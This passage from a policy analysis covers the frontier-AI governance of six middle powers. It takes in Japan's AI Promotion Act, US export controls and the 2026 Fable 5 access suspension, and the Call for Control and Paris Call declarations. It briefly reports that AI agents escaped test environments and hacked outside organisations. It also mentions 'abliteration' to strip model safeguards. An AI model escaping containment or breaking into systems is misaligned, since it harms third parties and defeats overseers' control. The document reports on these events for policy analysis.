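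Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup founded in 2023, is trying to avoid the race for compute. One of its founders, Llion Jones, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sakana became known for merging models that others have trained. Its software tries many combinations of their parameters, keeps the best and repeats the process. Merging takes very little compute, so a cap on training would hardly affect the company directly. However, its products can only be as current as the open models available to it, and a cap would slow the development of those models.

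At the end of 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a more concentrated plan. The government would spend about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6 billion) over five years to support a new company in which SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others would build a domestic model with a trillion parameters, in the same size class as Mistral Large 4. The average annual spending would be well under half of what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier project in 2027.

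Japan spends much more on chips. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 by Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other large Japanese firms, is working with IBM to produce 2-nanometre chips, close to the most advanced kind, in Hokkaido from 2027. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to it by 2025 and planned to raise the total to around ¥2.9 trillion, nearly three times the budget for the trillion-parameter model. The investment is risky because Rapidus has never mass-produced a chip and must win customers from Taiwan's TSMC. If it succeeds, Japan will be able to make advanced processors at home, as Samsung already can in South Korea, but it will still need someone to design processors that can compete with Nvidia's.

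### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The act mainly aims to encourage AI research and use. It sets up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister, tells the government to adopt a basic plan, and asks for guidelines that follow international norms. Companies must try to use AI actively and cooperate with government policy. The state may investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and then give the companies advice or guidance.

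The Act contains no fines, banned uses or compute threshold. An official who finds a dangerous model can ask its developer to act and can tell the public, but can compel action only under another law. Existing laws on copyright, personal data and product safety still apply. Large Japanese companies usually follow official guidance because they care about their reputation and deal with the same ministries year after year, but a foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo has less reason to follow it.

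The cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December 2025. Its goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it treats low use of AI by Japanese people and businesses as a problem at least as urgent as AI's risks. The plan also calls for enlarging the AI Safety Institute, which had a staff of only about thirty. Japan founded the institute in February 2024, a few months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. The institute writes guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but it cannot require a company to submit a model.

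### The Hiroshima process

Japan has put more of its effort on frontier models into international rules than into domestic ones. In May 2023 it used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process. That October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code lists eleven actions developers should take, including finding and reducing risks before and after release, allowing independent testing, reporting serious incidents, protecting their models against theft and helping people recognise AI-made content.

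Schwab and colleagues cite the process and the EU's AI Act as examples of rules for a class of models rather than a class of uses. Japan therefore accepted the principle that France resisted that same autumn. But the code is voluntary, and it covers "the most advanced" systems without defining the term.

In 2024 Japan formed a group of about fifty countries, including South Korea, that support the code. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, began to publish companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow it. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. Nobody checks the answers, but they are public and comparable, so a company that made a false claim would take some risk.

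The first action in the code is nearly the same as the main duty in South Korea's Article 32. Both call for a developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further conditions | none |
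| Duties for the largest models | reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | cooperate with policy; follow the Hiroshima code voluntarily |
| Fines | up to 30 million won, suspended for at least a year | none |
| Cap, licence or pause | none | none |

### Why only South Korea has a threshold

Distance from the frontier is a poor explanation for why South Korea adopted a compute threshold and Japan did not. South Korea is the closer of the two. If Japan cared mainly about its rank, it should have welcomed the same threshold, which would have applied only to foreign companies. Japan's planned trillion-parameter model would need 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the South Korean threshold, even if it trained on 15 trillion tokens and used every parameter on each one.

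South Korea's Act dates from 2024, two years before the government decided to build a frontier model, and its companies were then much further from 10²⁶ FLOP than they are now. Today the country is close enough to the frontier to expect dangerous models of its own, but still far enough away that the threshold doesn't burden it. Being in that position might lead a state to adopt a threshold, but South Korea was probably not yet in it in 2024.

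Legal tradition explains more of the difference between the two countries. Japanese ministries have long preferred guidance to orders, especially for new technologies, and Japanese "basic" and "promotion" laws often set goals without penalties. South Korean laws more often impose a duty and leave details, such as the threshold, to a decree. The EU finished its AI Act while the South Korean parliament was working on its own bill, and the South Korean law borrows the EU's structure of stricter rules for riskier uses and for very large models. South Korea is unusual in putting its rules in binding law, since Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law.

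Despite this tradition, a working group in Japan's governing party proposed a law in early 2024 under which the government would designate developers of powerful foundation models and require them to test for dangers and report to the state. A year later the government chose a law without such duties. Its experts argued that companies already followed voluntary rules and that strict ones might drive away investment. By then Trump had returned to office, and Japan had less reason to fear being the only large economy without binding rules.

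Industry wanted light rules in both countries. Japan's main business federation favoured guidelines, and South Korean startups complained that they could not prepare in time. The complaints seem to have made South Korea's law less strict without preventing it. The fines are tiny, the ministry suspended them, and the compute threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. South Korea's frontier project would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within its first week of training. The higher threshold may follow American practice, since California uses it too, but it also lets South Korean developers use more compute before they reach it.

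Industry had little reason to oppose Article 32 itself, because it affected no South Korean company. A similar threshold would have affected no Japanese company either, so industry pressure can explain why Japan has no threshold only if companies objected to binding duties in general, including ones that would not have applied to them. They probably did, because a government can easily lower a threshold once it is in law.

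## How far do these programs depend on American chips and models?

All six states rely on American chips. South Korea and Japan write their own AI laws, but both train their models mainly on Nvidia's processors. This dependence gives the US government some control over what all six can build, whatever their governments think about limits on frontier AI.

### What the CNAS index counts

CNAS's sovereign AI index includes a project if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests, and puts substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. By June 2026 the index listed 185 projects, 59% for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data.

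More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all these projects have a known American partner. Nvidia is listed as the GPU supplier for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and its true share is probably higher because some entries don't include a chip supplier.

These percentages count each project once, whatever its size, so a computing grant of about $4 million at the University of Cape Town weighs as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion government cloud. Money is much more concentrated than projects, with the ten largest spenders accounting for roughly 90% of disclosed investment. India has the most projects, with 11, but the UAE and Japan have most of the money.

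The share of projects in the CNAS index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in the first edition, in April 2026, to 37% in the August update. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 41 new projects in the first half of the year, and about half name no foreign partner, so the change comes from only about twenty projects. Some of those twenty may still run on foreign chips. Four-fifths of the new projects involve infrastructure, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology.

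About 40% of model projects now train from scratch instead of adapting a foreign model, the highest share yet. Of the 25 projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Chinese models barely appeared in the index before 2025, but six countries, including the UAE, now use them.

### How a state can lose access

A state can lose American AI within hours or over several years, depending on what it has bought. If people use a model through its developer's servers, the developer can cut them off the same day. Processors that a state already owns keep working after exports stop, but they fall further behind as the leaders install newer ones. A country that has downloaded an open model can keep using it.

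Moving from an American cloud to a national data centre makes a sudden loss of service less likely, but the state still depends on American chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Mistral also relies increasingly on Microsoft for financing and customers. Making chips at home would help, though perhaps less than Japan hopes, because US export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

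National budgets are the other constraint. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and expects it to reach several billion within a few years. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a training run costs $500 million today, then in three years one at the frontier would cost between

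$500 million × 2³ = $4 billion and $500 million × 3.5³ ≈ $21 billion.

India's AI mission has a little over $500 million for compute over five years, roughly enough for one run at today's assumed price. South Korea's frontier project has about $7 billion of public and private money. It could afford several runs now, and its processors will remain useful afterwards. But at the higher growth rate, a single run would cost three times South Korea's budget by the third year.

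Following the AI frontier costs much less than leading it, as Motif showed with its $15 million model. These states can afford to build useful models, but not to keep up on their own with five American companies whose capital spending Brookings expects to exceed $700 billion in 2026.

### Who may buy the chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which ranked countries by their access to advanced chips. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) explains that, with some exceptions, suppliers would need licences to ship anywhere outside a group of 18 allies, and that most countries would have a quota of total processing power. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists France and Japan among the trusted allies. South Korea was also one, but India,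 the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which it had never enforced. Bilateral deals replaced it, beginning with the Gulf agreements that month. In July 2026 Washington further improved the UAE's terms. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the UAE had been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status that only India shared at the time.

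With quotas, each government would have known how much it could buy. Access under bilateral deals depends more on what a government can offer, such as investment or military cooperation, and Washington can reopen the terms.

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Its replacement restores the earlier licence requirements, which vary by country group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those requirements covered Saudi Arabia, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) shows, but not France, India, Japan or South Korea. The new rule also requires licences for the UAE, with an exception for approved recipients, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

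| State | January 2025 rule, never enforced | Rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France, Japan, South Korea | trusted allies | no general licence requirement |
| India | quota | no general licence requirement |
| UAE | quota | licence needed, except for approved recipients |
| Saudi Arabia | quota | licence needed |

### Pax Silica

The United States also wants its partners to coordinate their supply chains. Pax Silica, a US-led group, covers critical minerals, chips, computing infrastructure and models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU.

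France at first opposed the EU joining, according to Brookings, but the EU joined in late June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline because of an American order. Anger at American control evidently did not stop European governments from wanting to be part of an American supply chain.

Joining Pax Silica may limit which other initiatives a state can join. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings describes in detail. According to the draft, signing Pax Silica is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft doesn't name China, and Brookings warns that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers building AI together. The draft was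 undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

### Who could use the models in 2026

For nearly three weeks in 2026, the US government kept foreigners from using two of the most capable American models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and covered Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. It applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

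Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was legally a licence requirement, not a ban. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. It replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details that would let outsiders check it.

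On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable would return to users worldwide on 1 July.

By early June, Anthropic's program for trusted partners had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. When the controls ended, only selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government on the rest, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some foreign partners therefore still had no access.

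OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June it offered the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. General release was due on 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The delay affected most Americans as much as foreigners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, DW reported.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had not needed permission, because an executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to Fortune (2026), the order instead set up voluntary early access for the government for up to 30 days before release. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to take an Anthropic model off the market. While the Commerce order lasted, it worked as a frontier limit in the strict sense, although it applied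 to only one company and had no published threshold.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. It treats access to a model as an export, which Mayer Brown calls novel because BIS had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so Washington controls foreign use of models more through individual orders and requests than through a general rule.

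### Could Washington impose a limit alone?

If the United States can decide what runs on its chips, it could cap training in these six states without asking them. The November rule gives it some of that control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips in any foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each.

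The rule can also apply to chips already installed, because a data centre that later starts serving such customers needs American authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. Washington could turn this into a cap by requiring the same authorisation for any training run above a certain size, whoever the customer is.

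Such a cap would work better if it were set high. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs thousands of chips for months, which is hard to hide. But 300 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. The November rule depends on sellers and data centres checking their customers, and a government secretly training its own model would be unlikely to report itself. Inspectors could detect the training, but they would need that government's consent to enter.

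US limits on remote access to chips also face legal obstacles. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers. A court might conclude that BIS still needs that bill.

The six states' ability to retaliate varies. South Korea makes memory that Nvidia's processors need, Japan supplies materials and chipmaking equipment, and France's EU partner the Netherlands is home to ASML. Brookings advises these countries not to use their positions as weapons, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The countries might reconsider if Washington stopped their training runs while American companies continued theirs. The Gulf states could withhold money and energy, but they have no comparable control over chip production.

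The US government would also have to want a cap. The executive order of 2 June suggests that it is reluctant to bind American developers by law. If it restrained only foreign developers, followers would be worse off than under a freeze, because the leaders could keep advancing. The six governments' opposition might not stop the United States from restricting their largest training runs. It would matter much more for a treaty with low caps and inspections, which could not work without their cooperation.

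### Does being cut off make states resist a cap?

An unreliable supplier gives a country a reason to build its own models, and a country that builds large models has more to lose from a cap. The first claim is well supported. CNAS finds that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign providers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that people abroad mostly saw the Fable order as an American "kill switch", and that it strengthened the case for sovereign AI. Fear of catastrophe played little part in these discussions.

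The Fable order cannot explain most of the trend, though. The number of from-scratch projects had roughly doubled every year before it, and the CNAS data end in June 2026, too soon to show much response. The workshop took place on 17 June, only five days after the order. South Korean officials justified their new frontier project mainly by citing Mythos's capabilities, which would have been a reason to build even if access had been secure.

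The second step depends on the level of the cap. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. If a model of that size used all its parameters on 15 trillion tokens, its training would take

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is about 6% of a cap at 10²⁶. A government that wants such a model as insurance could accept the cap without giving up anything it plans to build. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴, the largest model it could train on the same text would have about 11 billion parameters, and it would have good reason to object. South Korea is different because it wants a model close to China's best, which may need more than 10²⁶.

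Being cut off could even make a state more willing to accept limits in exchange for secure access. The Stanford memo discusses a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier models and the other country makes safety and security commitments. This would suit India, which has asked for access and has data and a large market to offer. But few governments currently trust American guarantees, and a guarantee that Washington could quickly cancel would not justify much of a concession. Many governments also care more about jobs and development than about catastrophic risk.

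### Building together

Middle powers could instead share the cost of a frontier model. The OECD post compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training is a large one-time effort however many people use the model, so countries save most by sharing that part. Each could then run a copy on its own machines and keep its data at home. If six countries split a $4 billion training run equally, each would pay about $670 million, less than a fifth of what the South Korean state is putting into its frontier project.

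The post cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as proof that countries can build together at this scale. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who have already left for California.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, at least for now. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days, though scientists couldn't use the machine for other work during that time. Keeping up after that would be harder, since Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

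Brookings proposes a less ambitious plan, in which middle powers would share some large training runs, computing centres and testing, but concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where buyers care who controls the system. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, giving those companies reliable customers. Brookings sees a starting point in Noetra, a Japanese venture with money from 44 companies and organisations that is developing models for robots. Sony, SoftBank and Preferred Networks are taking part, and Noetra appears to be the national company that Japanese newspapers described at the end of 2025.

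Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, nearly three times as many as South Korea's frontier project. At the speed assumed for that project, they would pass 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. This hardware is frontier-scale by 2026 standards, but the United States could refuse to supply it. A joint project would have the same weakness unless its members stockpiled chips or found another supplier.

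Money and politics are even bigger obstacles. Brookings estimates that its plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the available European and national funds total tens of billions. The EU could borrow more, but every member must agree to its long-term budget. Member governments also compete over who will host the computers and whose company will lead. Some of them cooperate on research through the EFAI laboratory, but not yet on a frontier model.

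Washington could also tempt members away from a joint project one by one, the same problem Leicht sees in a coalition to halt AI. The Stanford memo predicts that Washington would offer members separate deals if it saw their project as a threat. Japan and South Korea would be especially vulnerable to such offers because they depend on American military protection. Supporters of pooling can answer that members would bargain better as a group than alone.

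## What did the six governments do when control of frontier AI was proposed in autumn 2026?

The proposals followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. In July OpenAI said its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei called for slower development, as did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI.

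Governments answered with two joint texts, one led by Finland and Norway and one by France. Neither proposes a cap or a pause.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call is about 250 words long and makes three requests, each to a different group.

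Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

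For now, the first request is an appeal to companies rather than a limit on frontier AI. The signatories don't say who would penalise a developer for skipping a test, or what should happen to a model that fails one.

The third request returns to the work on severe-risk thresholds that governments began in Seoul and dropped in Paris. Hindustan Times points out that the signatories neither specified the thresholds nor set up an agency, so governments would have to negotiate both.

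Convening states is also a mild power. Suppose tests show that a new model can break into an electricity company's network without human help, which crosses an agreed threshold. The institution would call governments together to decide whether to act. Unless some national law stopped it, the developer could release the model while the governments talked.

Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut down a country's program itself. An AI agency built the same way would depend on the Security Council to enforce its findings, and the United States and China each hold a veto there. It could still tell governments what developers were doing, which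 governments now learn mostly from the developers themselves.

Stubb also preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20, under Britain's coming presidency, would take it up, because both are more focused than the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* (2026) relays these remarks from Politico.

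Of the six states, France and Japan belong to the G7, and all but the UAE belong to the G20. Moving the idea to the G20 would therefore involve five governments that had not endorsed it at the launch.

The Straits Times and DCNews both report that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down, although warnings from company heads had prompted them to act. A government that objected only to a pause or a cap therefore had no reason to refuse to sign.

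### Who signed in September

The UAE was the only one of the six governments among the first signatories. Its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, signed on its behalf. The official list contains no leader from France, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea or Japan.

News reports gave different numbers of signatories because they counted different things. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. DCNews mistakenly reported the 22 leaders as 22 states.

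The official list also shows that France was not a signatory at the launch on 21 September, a point on which reports conflict. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) correctly reported France as absent, along with Britain, Japan and India. The call stayed open to new endorsements, so a later report that counts France as a signatory could be correct only if France joined after the launch.

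Von der Leyen's signature did not commit France. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the list, and France, Italy and Poland were not among them.

France was preparing to lead on the subject itself and may have stayed out because it preferred not to join someone else's text first. It convened the Security Council two days after the launch and produced its own declaration seven weeks later. It is unlikely that France stayed out because it disliked the content. Macron himself called for an international AI organisation when he met Pope Leo XIV, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Agence France-Presse. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing candidate for the French presidency, welcomed this call as consistent with what the pope, China and some twenty other states had proposed.

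The other four absences are harder to interpret. In Seoul, all four governments had backed work on severe risks and testing, and the September call includes India's concern about unequal access to AI. Any of the four might have disliked the proposed institution, wanted more time or been reluctant to annoy Washington. The organisers, both Nordic, may also not have approached all of them.

Geography may have played a part. India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, but neither did any other government in South or East Asia, including those with no frontier AI ambitions. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the UAE did sign, although The Straits Times calls Singapore the only Asian signatory.

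### France takes the subject to the Security Council

On 23 September, France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI. Altman and Amodei briefed the members, according to the Associated Press. The United States rejected global governance of AI, as its delegate had in New Delhi in February. China, which had launched its own international AI organisation in July, replied to the United States.

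The American position was no surprise, as the Jakarta Post reported that Trump had vowed the previous Saturday not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The next day, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. Washington was willing to talk to its main rival about AI while opposing a global institution. A US-China channel might reduce the danger to everyone, but it would give the six states no say.

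Of the six, only France had a seat on the Council in 2026. The meeting is good evidence that France wanted governments to treat frontier AI as a security problem, but it provides almost no evidence about what the other five wanted.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty participants, at the Élysée and by video, including Altman, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, American treasury secretary Scott Bessent and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the meeting as a continuation of talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian. The meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that governments and companies could sign.

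The signatories first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. If two laboratories tested whether the same model could help with cyberattacks, outsiders could then compare their findings.

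Part of this work would build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes. Japan and South Korea are members, so their experts could contribute to the common methods even though their governments did not sign.

The second commitment, on responsibility, includes the declaration's strongest phrase, a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". National authorities establish or recognise these standards, so what the promise requires of developers depends on each country's rules, and it requires little where no standards are binding. Policymakers also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

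Under this heading, developers of frontier models promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements, and build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise directly addresses the summer's incidents, in which agents broke into outside systems during tests.

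The declaration gives "pauses" as an example of what these shutdown mechanisms might do. Developers promise to be able to pause their own models, but not to stop developing more advanced ones, and nobody else can order them to stop.

In another clause, on open-weight models, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which alters a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They want to reduce this danger while keeping the benefits of open models for research and innovation. This wording suits Mistral, which releases open models, and Sakana AI, which merges them.

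The third commitment is to share information. Companies and governments would report serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, classify them in the same way and warn one another quickly. Governments would offer confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The participants would also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is much more tentative than the institution proposed in the September call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.

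| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | political leaders | political leaders, companies and civil society groups |
| Testing | mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | a common framework; independent evaluation where appropriate |
| Incidents | shared reporting | shared reporting, rapid alerts and channels for whistleblowers |
| International body | explore a new institution | use existing networks; explore a cooperation mechanism |
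| Thresholds | capability thresholds, with no levels given | none |
| Shutdown | none | developers must be able to stop their own models |
| Cap or pause on development | none | none |

The Paris Call is more detailed but weaker on testing. It does not require testing before release, perhaps because it needed signatures from the companies whose models would be tested. In return, the companies made promises in their own names, which no company had done in September.

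### Does it have any force?

The French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, Stanciuc notes. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the United States and China.

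The criticism is fair. Suppose a company that signed the Paris Call discovers that its new model can evade human oversight. It has promised to disclose the risk and to have a way of switching the model off, but the company itself decides whether to do so. In the EU, the Commission could step in using powers it already had under the AI Act.

In one respect, the Paris Call is less demanding of companies than the voluntary commitments from the Seoul summit. It mentions those commitments as groundwork but does not repeat the promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot control.

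A defender of the Paris Call could reply that shared tests and incident reports have to come first, because governments can't agree on a limit until they can measure what it would apply to. Public test results would also make it harder for a company to claim that a dangerous model was safe. But this argument works only if some government later acts on the results, and the Paris Call doesn't commit any government to do that.

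### Who signed in November

Governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway). It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups, including LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation.

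The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and leaves out Sakana AI. Its nine states are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, so Dutch officials may have copied the list of participants. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that eight countries participated and six signed. Stanciuc, writing after the Dutch list was published, also gives six states and includes Sakana AI. The Japanese government said that it had not signed, so the Dutch list is wrong about Japan.

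France was the only one of the six states to sign the Paris Call. The Canadian list includes five other governments, all of which had endorsed the Call for Control in September, so France was the only state Macron added. The Paris Call also cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork, which is another reason to think that France had accepted the substance of the September call, whether or not it ever joined.

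Dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list of participants in November and asked whether Macron was bypassing the EU. France signed that month without the European Commission, which had signed in September when France did not. Finland and the Netherlands, both EU members, signed both times.

The UAE did not sign in Paris, although neighbouring Bahrain signed both texts. No leader from the UAE, India, Saudi Arabia or South Korea attended the meeting, so the absence of these four countries from the list of signatories is weak evidence of opposition.

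Of the six states' own AI companies, only Mistral and Sakana AI signed. The South Korean and Emirati companies that had joined the Seoul commitments are not on either list. Google and Meta also did not sign.

Sakana AI risked little by signing, because most of the developers' promises apply to those who build frontier models. Mistral has more at stake because it trains large models and wants to train larger ones. But the AI Act already regulates such models, so the Paris Call adds little even for Mistral.

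### Why Japan took part but did not sign

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the Paris meeting online. She warned that AI was creating new security problems through cyberattacks and loss of control, and that only international cooperation could deal with them, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduces a post in which Prime Minister Takaichi said Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe. But she thought governments could reach it in various ways, including through different forms of oversight, and wanted further international discussion of how to combine innovation with safety. She promoted Japan's Hiroshima AI Process as a common basis for AI governance. She also said Japan was reviewing its AI Promotion Act and related rules and hoped to host an AI summit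 soon.

The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that Japan had decided not to sign the Paris Call because it should not prejudge any specific approach at this stage, as the Egyptian news site Elbalad reports in *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي* (2026). ASCII.jp reports that the government was still considering its response in light of the international debate. Japan might therefore still join.

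The Paris Call's oversight requirement may have been the obstacle for Japan. Governments and companies that sign promise to comply with safety standards under the supervision of national authorities. Signing would have committed Takaichi to stricter supervision than Japan's guidance-based law provides, while her government was still reviewing that law. Neither she nor Kihara gave this reason, but it fits what both said.

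The short notice may also have mattered. Explaining why Takaichi attended, Kihara said France had announced the meeting only in the second half of the previous week, according to Jiji Press. That left a few days to prepare. Takaichi had faced criticism at home for missing a video conference of G7 leaders in October, so she had a reason to attend even if Japan was not ready to sign.

The Paris Call contains neither a cap nor a pause, so Japan's decision cannot have been a rejection of either. The decision also does not show that Japan opposes testing, because Takaichi offered to cooperate with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information, which covers much of the first and third commitments.

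### A later text, and the six states side by side

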